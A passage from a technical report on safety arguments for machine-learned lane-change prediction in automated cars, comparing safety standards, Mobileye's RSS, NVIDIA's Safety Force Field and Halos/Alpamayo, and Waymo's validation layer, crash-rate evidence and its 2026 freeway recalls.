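| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A memory fault freezes the last forecast |
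| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a malfunction | The predictor works as designed but expects a car to leave its lane, and the car stays |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of machine learning in road vehicles | The training data contains too few lane changes near ramps |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | The developer has to show that the envelope catches wrong forecasts |

Most wrong forecasts fall under ISO 21448 because they occur without a fault. Regulation 157 makes the same distinction, using "functional safety" for risks from faults and "operational safety" for risks from the limits of a working system, such as a missed detection.

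ISO 26262 matters more for the envelope, which has to work when the predictor fails. It grades risks by integrity level and sets stricter development requirements for higher levels. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* describes two of the methods engineers use, failure mode analysis, which traces a fault in one component to its effects, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes. In a fault tree, a lane-change crash happens only if the planner proposes a dangerous move and the envelope fails to stop it. Engineers may multiply the probabilities of these two events only if the events are independent.

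Liu and colleagues argue that these standards concentrate on the vehicle's own systems and neglect its effect on traffic, such as hard braking that causes a crash behind. This criticism is slightly overstated for ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, including needless braking by a system that works as designed. But an argument about components does not give a crash rate.

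One proposal is for independent testers to treat the vehicle as a black box and estimate its crash rate in simulated traffic. Dangerous behavior is rare, so the simulation makes it more common and adjusts the estimate to compensate. If reckless cut-ins are 1,000 times as frequent as in real traffic, each crash they cause counts as a thousandth of a crash. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are and whether the assumed frequency of their mistakes is correct.

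### A safety argument for a lane-change predictor

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a wrong prediction will not make the ego vehicle cause a collision during a lane change. When the envelope is used for checking, the argument works only if every row of this table holds.

| What has to be true | Evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts cannot loosen the envelope or bypass it | Design review, and tests with deliberately reversed forecasts | Few published designs report such tests |
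| The required distances are correct | A machine-checked proof, and verification that the code matches it | The KeYmaera X proof covers only lengthwise motion |
| Measured positions and speeds are within the assumed error | Tests of the sensors and perception software against known positions | The predictor and the envelope may share a faulty sensor |
| The car responds and brakes as assumed | Timing tests under heavy load, brake tests, and analysis of faults | Slow responses and slippery roads can cluster |
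| Other drivers stay within the assumed limits | Recorded traffic, near-crashes and crash data | Recordings contain few extreme maneuvers |
| Abandoning the lane change is safe | Tests with cars behind and on both sides | Simulated drivers may react too well |

The table does not include the predictor's accuracy, which affects how often the ego vehicle abandons a lane change and therefore how often it depends on the last row. A developer still has to measure that accuracy, but the argument would still be valid if it were 95 percent instead of 98.

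The row on other drivers is the weakest because developers can improve a proof, a sensor or a brake, but they cannot make other people drive within a limit. When the automated vehicle is beside another car, the RSS proof also depends on the other driver responding properly.

Recorded traffic gives only limited support for such a limit. Even if none of the 110,500 vehicles in highD exceeded the assumed sideways acceleration, as many as about one in 37,000 drivers could still do so. At that rate, an automated car that drives beside 200 vehicles an hour would meet such a driver roughly every 180 hours. Most of those encounters would be harmless, because the driver would swerve away from the car or with enough room to spare, but the recordings cannot show how many would be harmful.

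A higher limit would cover more of these drivers but would rule out driving side by side in narrow lanes. Developers can instead monitor their cars in service, record every time another driver exceeds a limit, and revise the limit or restrict where the cars drive. The safety case then depends on continued reporting after approval, and some drivers will exceed the limit before developers revise it.

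## Layered safety in commercial systems: Mobileye, NVIDIA and Waymo

Mobileye, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the robotaxi company Waymo have each described safety checks for software that drives a car. They explain the principles fairly well but say much less about how the checks connect to the learned driving software, even though that connection determines what happens when a forecast is wrong.

### Mobileye: limits the planner cannot exceed

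RSS, as Mobileye published it in 2017, is a simple check on a learned planner. It does not restrict the planner until the gap to another vehicle falls below the required distance. If the planner then calls for acceleration because it predicts that the car ahead will change lanes, but RSS requires braking for that car, the ego vehicle brakes.

Redundancy in this design comes from the independent sensing subsystems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed.

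Mobileye leaves the braking rates and response times in its published rules for regulators to set, so someone who knows only the formulas cannot tell what gap a Mobileye car will keep or how often the rules will override its planner.

Mobileye's own robotaxi service may provide more evidence. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that the company will compete in one American city with carmakers that buy its self-driving system. Mobileye's cameras, chips and software are already in more than 230 million cars, but people drive nearly all of them, so their record provides little evidence about RSS as a check on a driverless planner.

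### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA developed the Safety Force Field as an alternative to RSS. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a safety procedure. A car's procedure is to brake at least as hard as a set schedule requires until it stops, while steering predictably. A second schedule describes the hardest braking physically possible. The car's claimed set is all the space it could occupy at each moment if its braking stays between the two schedules.

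The rule requires each road user to act before its claimed set overlaps another's, either by carrying out its safety procedure or by doing something that reduces the overlap at least as much.

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car, both at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle's procedure is to brake at 6 m/s², which stops it in 75 meters. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², which stops it in 56 meters. The claimed sets touch when the gap shrinks to 19 meters, and the ego vehicle must then brake. The front car doesn't have to brake, because slowing down would close the gap faster.

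The proof uses a quantity called the safety potential, written here as P. It is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. With x_ego and x_other for the states of the two vehicles, the chain rule splits its rate of change into two parts:

dP/dt = (∂P/∂x_ego) · (dx_ego/dt) + (∂P/∂x_other) · (dx_other/dt).

The ego vehicle's action affects only the first part, and the other driver's action affects only the second. A vehicle's claimed set never grows while that vehicle carries out the safety procedure, so the procedure keeps its part at zero or below. If both vehicles keep their parts at zero or below, P cannot rise, and claimed sets that start apart stay apart. If the other driver fails to do this, the cars may collide, but the ego vehicle has not added to the danger. RSS provides the same kind of guarantee.

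The software works out which combinations of steering and acceleration are allowed. If a car cuts in closely from the right, the ego vehicle may brake and swerve left, but it may not accelerate or swerve right. If another car is also close on the left, the ego vehicle can only brake hard and follow the road. That action is always allowed, so the software always has at least one permitted action.

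The gray car's claimed set depends on its measured motion and assumed procedure, so a forecast that the car will leave its lane does not change the set. The Safety Force Field is therefore suited to use as a check. Its guarantee assumes that the gray car will behave at least as well as its procedure, so it does not cover a sudden swerve into the ego vehicle, and neither does the RSS guarantee.

### How the Safety Force Field differs from RSS

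The choice of steering procedure has a large effect during lane changes. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, developers can have each braking car hold its steering angle, continue straight in its current direction, or line up with the road. Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s and moving left at 1 m/s, with the gray car 1.6 meters away. If it continues straight, it drifts 2.5 meters to the left while stopping, so the claimed sets already overlap. If it lines up with the road, slowing its sideways motion at 0.8 m/s², it drifts only 0.63 meters.

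Nistér and colleagues recommend following the road's shape at high speed so that the car can handle curves. They add that software usually has less redundancy in detecting lanes than in detecting obstacles. A wrong lane estimate can therefore change the claimed set, even though no forecast is involved.

RSS required 1.41 meters in the same situation, mostly because it includes the response time. The Safety Force Field leaves response time out of its rule, and developers are expected to add their own margin. Adding a half-second response time at 1 m/s raises its distance from 0.63 meters to 1.13. Nistér and colleagues argue that a standard should be based on when a car starts to brake, regardless of its computer's speed. That is sensible, but the distances without the added margin are shorter than a real car would need.

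RSS measures lengthwise and sideways distances separately and requires at least one of them to be safe. Nistér and colleagues object that this prevents a car from ever pushing diagonally into a crowded lane at low speed, because it is too close in both directions. Their method compares the actual shapes of the cars' claimed sets, the space each car would cover while braking. At 2 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs only 33 centimeters to stop, so its claimed set is barely longer than the car itself and the ego vehicle can edge in. This helps with the freezing problem but leaves little room for a driver behind who speeds up. If that driver accelerated at 2 m/s² for one second before noticing the ego vehicle, they would come an extra meter closer.

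RSS includes a right-of-way rule, while NVIDIA handles right of way in a separate layer from the Safety Force Field, so that avoiding obstacles never depends on reading a sign or a traffic light. A car can therefore drive into an intersection and stop there, as the Cruise car did partway through its turn, and still obey the Safety Force Field.

The procedure for pedestrians can be much less orderly, such as running in any direction as fast as they can, which makes their claimed set resemble the reachable sets used in Munich. The software assumes that hidden road users are present behind parked vehicles and at blind corners wherever it is reasonable to expect them.

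To handle perception errors, Nistér and colleagues propose calculating the constraints separately for three perception systems and allowing an action if it satisfies at least two of the three sets. If each system misses an object once in 1,000 cases, and the misses are independent, at least two will miss it in about three of every million cases. Requiring an action to satisfy all three sets would cut this to one in a billion. But if each system also detects a nonexistent object once in 1,000 cases, this stricter rule would cause needless braking in about three of every 1,000 cases, compared with three in a million under the majority rule. The majority rule is a reasonable compromise, provided fog or glare does not affect two systems at once.

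### Halos and Alpamayo: two drivers in one car

NVIDIA's current software, DRIVE AV, runs two complete driving systems, or stacks, side by side. NVIDIA describes one as a safety-certified perception and planning stack and the other as an end-to-end stack that uses its Alpamayo model. Alpamayo produces a path for the car from camera images and other data. NVIDIA uses the name Halos for its whole safety program, from chips to testing, but sometimes just for the conventional checks beside the learned model.

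In *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, Hawkins quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on why the company keeps the conventional stack. "We don't know what it can't do," Huang says of Alpamayo. Hawkins adds that other companies also combine learned networks with explicit safety rules, but that Tesla relies on learned networks alone.

NVIDIA executives have described the choice between the two stacks in three ways. In TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), Huang says that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler stack when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) covers a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, a vice president, in which the car picks the safer and more comfortable of the two paths. Ali Kani, head of the automotive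 business, told the writer Ksenia Se that the conventional stack blocks forbidden actions, such as turning right on red where a sign prohibits it.

These arrangements would respond differently if Alpamayo wrongly expected the gray car to leave its lane.

| Source | How the car decides | Effect of the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, in TechInformed | Uses the conventional stack when confidence is low | If the forecast is confident, the learned driver stays in control |
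| Tariq, in RoboHorizon | Picks the better of two paths | Depends on whether the scoring uses the same forecast |
| Kani, in Se | Conventional stack blocks forbidden actions | Blocked, if the rules include a measured distance to the gray car |

Switching based on confidence is the weakest of the three approaches. Zoox blamed its Las Vegas crash on a confident prediction, and Wan and colleagues showed that a check gives no protection if high confidence can switch it off. The evaluator might judge confidence independently of Alpamayo, but Huang did not explain how it works.

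The three accounts could all describe parts of one system. NVIDIA told S&P Global that the two stacks work together with "classical safety guardrails", which suggests that a further check applies after the car has chosen a path. A June 2026 NVIDIA article describes these guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that include automatic emergency braking and blind spot monitoring. The article does not mention the Safety Force Field, so it is unclear whether the new cars still use it. Emergency braking for an obstacle ahead would not stop the ego vehicle from moving sideways into the gray car. Elsewhere, NVIDIA lists evasive steering and threat detection on all sides, which might prevent this.

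The driver is currently the last safeguard in the Mercedes-Benz CLA that uses this software. The car is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. On a drive through San Francisco, Se noticed some needless braking and hesitation. The planned driverless version will have two main computers and a lidar sensor, so that it can keep going if one part fails.

According to NVIDIA's 2025 safety report, when conditions move outside the system's limits, for example in sudden heavy rain, the system is designed to hand control to the driver, or to come to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. A driverless car can only stop. Neither response helps when the software has not recognized that its forecast is wrong.

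### How much of NVIDIA's design outsiders can check

Anyone can test the open Alpamayo models, including the 32-billion-parameter version NVIDIA (2026) released in June, but these tests do not evaluate the car itself. Se explains that the open models are teacher models for training the smaller ones that run in vehicles, and cites NVIDIA's warning that Alpamayo lacks redundant safety mechanisms and is not a full driving stack.

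NVIDIA has described the kind of evidence it thinks a safety case needs. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, sets a target of no more than one fatal failure in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. It also gives example targets for single functions, such as no more than one camera error relevant to lane changes in 10,000 hours for a driverless car.

For one error in 10,000 hours to become only one death in 10 million hours, the rest of the system and good luck must together prevent a death in 999 of every 1,000 such errors. A safety layer that uses the same faulty camera data would prevent very few of those deaths.

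Even a smaller target, such as less than one failure in 20,000 hours, takes about 60,000 hours of driving without a failure to demonstrate with 95 percent confidence. NVIDIA therefore relies heavily on simulation. It tests how realistic the simulation is by replaying recorded drives and comparing the results with what happened on the road.

Topan and colleagues report that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed the driverless system's plans for managing and testing safety against three of the standards used in safety cases. The assessment does not show that the finished car meets the targets or that its safety checks are independent of Alpamayo.

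### Waymo: a validation layer beside the learned model

Waymo revealed more about its software in December 2025. It did so to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets, according to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025).

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with three main parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire but the lanes around it are clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around. The third part predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The car runs a smaller model trained to imitate the large one, and a "separate and rigorous" validation layer verifies the paths that the smaller model generates.

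The separation may be incomplete, because the part of the model that makes the predictions and paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo does not specify what these signals are. If they are only the measured positions and speeds of other vehicles, the validation layer can still catch a path based on a wrong forecast, though any perception error would affect it too. If they include predicted motion, the layer may accept a path into the gray car's space because it relies on the same wrong forecast as the planner.

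Waymo also uses the large model to build the simulator that tests the driving software and the "Critic" that looks for poor driving in recorded trips. This speeds up improvements, but a type of hazard that the model does not recognize could go unnoticed in driving, simulation and review. Human reviewers, crash reports and police complaints are valuable partly because they can reveal hazards that the model misses.

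Waymo does not describe what the car does when the validation layer rejects a path. The car could follow an earlier path, generate a new one or brake. In an older safety report, Waymo (2020) listed a safe stop as the fallback, and that may still be the case.

### What a fleet's crash rate can show

Waymo has much more driverless experience than Mobileye or NVIDIA. In December 2025, it reported more than 100 million driverless miles and less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. In a newer analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Rivers cites a company figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

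The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Crash rates vary between cities, between freeways and side streets, and between day and night, and people do not report every minor crash. Still, errors in the human benchmark would have to be severe to explain all of the 82 percent difference.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At an average of 20 mph, 270 million miles is 13.5 million hours. Even with no fatal crashes, that much driving would only show that the fatal crash rate is below about one per 4.5 million hours. Topan and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one per 1 million to 10 million hours, depending on the region.

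None of these figures isolates the effect of the validation layer. Suppose one fleet's planner proposes 10 dangerous paths per million miles and its validation layer stops nine of them. Another fleet's planner proposes one, and its validation layer fails to stop it. Both fleets have one crash per million miles, although the second fleet's layer prevented none. The crash rate also includes crashes caused by other drivers and any caused by the validation layer braking needlessly, and it depends on where and how fast the cars drive.

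To measure the layer's effect, Waymo would have to count how often the layer rejects a path and simulate what would have happened if the vehicle had followed it. Waymo could also feed the software wrong forecasts in simulation, with the layer on and off, which likewise requires no additional crashes.

A good average safety record can also hide a risk concentrated on one group. Topan and colleagues repeat Philip Koopman's example of an automated fleet that is safer than human drivers overall, but whose crashes mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests, many of whom would be road workers.

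Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) therefore has reason to use twelve separate criteria when deciding whether software is ready for release. It acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to make that decision.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's November 2026 recalls involved hazards that a collision envelope does not address. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signaled them to. Rivers reports that the recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

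Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. It counted three more on November 9, when cars drove into an active construction zone. A day later, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then banned Waymo from its freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries, so these incidents would not have changed its crash rate.

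An envelope based only on distances and speeds classifies an empty closed lane as safe. If there is no vehicle within hundreds of meters, RSS permits the car to continue, and the Safety Force Field finds no overlapping claimed sets. The cones and signs mean that workers may be nearby, but the equations have no term for that possibility.

Suppose a car enters the closed lane at 29 m/s (65 mph), and a worker steps out from behind a truck 40 meters ahead. With a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 85 meters to stop, so it hits the worker at 23 m/s (83 km/h). An envelope could prevent this by assuming someone might be behind the truck. Developers reasonably leave that assumption out on an open freeway, where pedestrians are very rare. The software would have to add it after recognizing the closure, so the envelope depends on the same scene understanding that has already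 failed.

Police signals raise a similar problem. An officer may stop a car at an empty intersection because an ambulance is coming or people are about to cross. If the car sets off again, it may not violate any safety distance until it is already in the way. The police vehicles holding back traffic were also moving obstacles that a car could pass with enough room, and the envelope does not encode the rule against passing them.

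A rule-based layer can forbid such actions, as NVIDIA's does with turns on red, but it must first detect the cones or interpret the gesture. Waymo's vision-language model is meant for such unusual scenes, but it evidently did not prevent these incidents. Waymo has not said whether the error was in that model or elsewhere in the software.

According to Rivers, the company solved one of the two problems with software before it filed the recalls and was still working on the other. For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways to avoid the closed lanes. This restriction is crude but effective, and it does not depend on the software recognizing the hazard.

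### The designs side by side

The table compares what the companies have described. Two rows cover published methods, RSS and the Safety Force Field, and the other two cover complete driving systems.

| Design | Independent of the forecast | Power to overrule the learned driver | Action when no safe plan exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye's RSS | Yes, for the required distances | Yes | Brake as the rules require, and evade if that is legal |
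| NVIDIA's Safety Force Field | Yes, apart from the assumed procedures | Yes | Brake hard and follow the road |
| NVIDIA's Halos with Alpamayo | Claimed, without details | Yes for some traffic rules; otherwise the accounts differ | Hand over to the driver or make a safe stop |
| Waymo's validation layer | Unclear, because the learned model supplies signals to it | Implied, but not described | Not described; a safe stop in the 2020 report |

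The claim of independence comes from NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, which mentions "independent safety checks" without explaining how they work. Those checks and Waymo's may well be independent. Both companies have good reasons to keep the details of their models secret, but they could publish each check's inputs without revealing how the learned driver works. This would show whether the checks use predicted motion.

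Nearly every entry in the last column ends with the car stopping. Stopping is a good default on a city street, but in a fast freeway lane or the middle of an intersection, the stopped car becomes an obstacle. The Safety Force Field always permits stopping because its proof assumes that other drivers brake in time, which those following too closely often cannot do.
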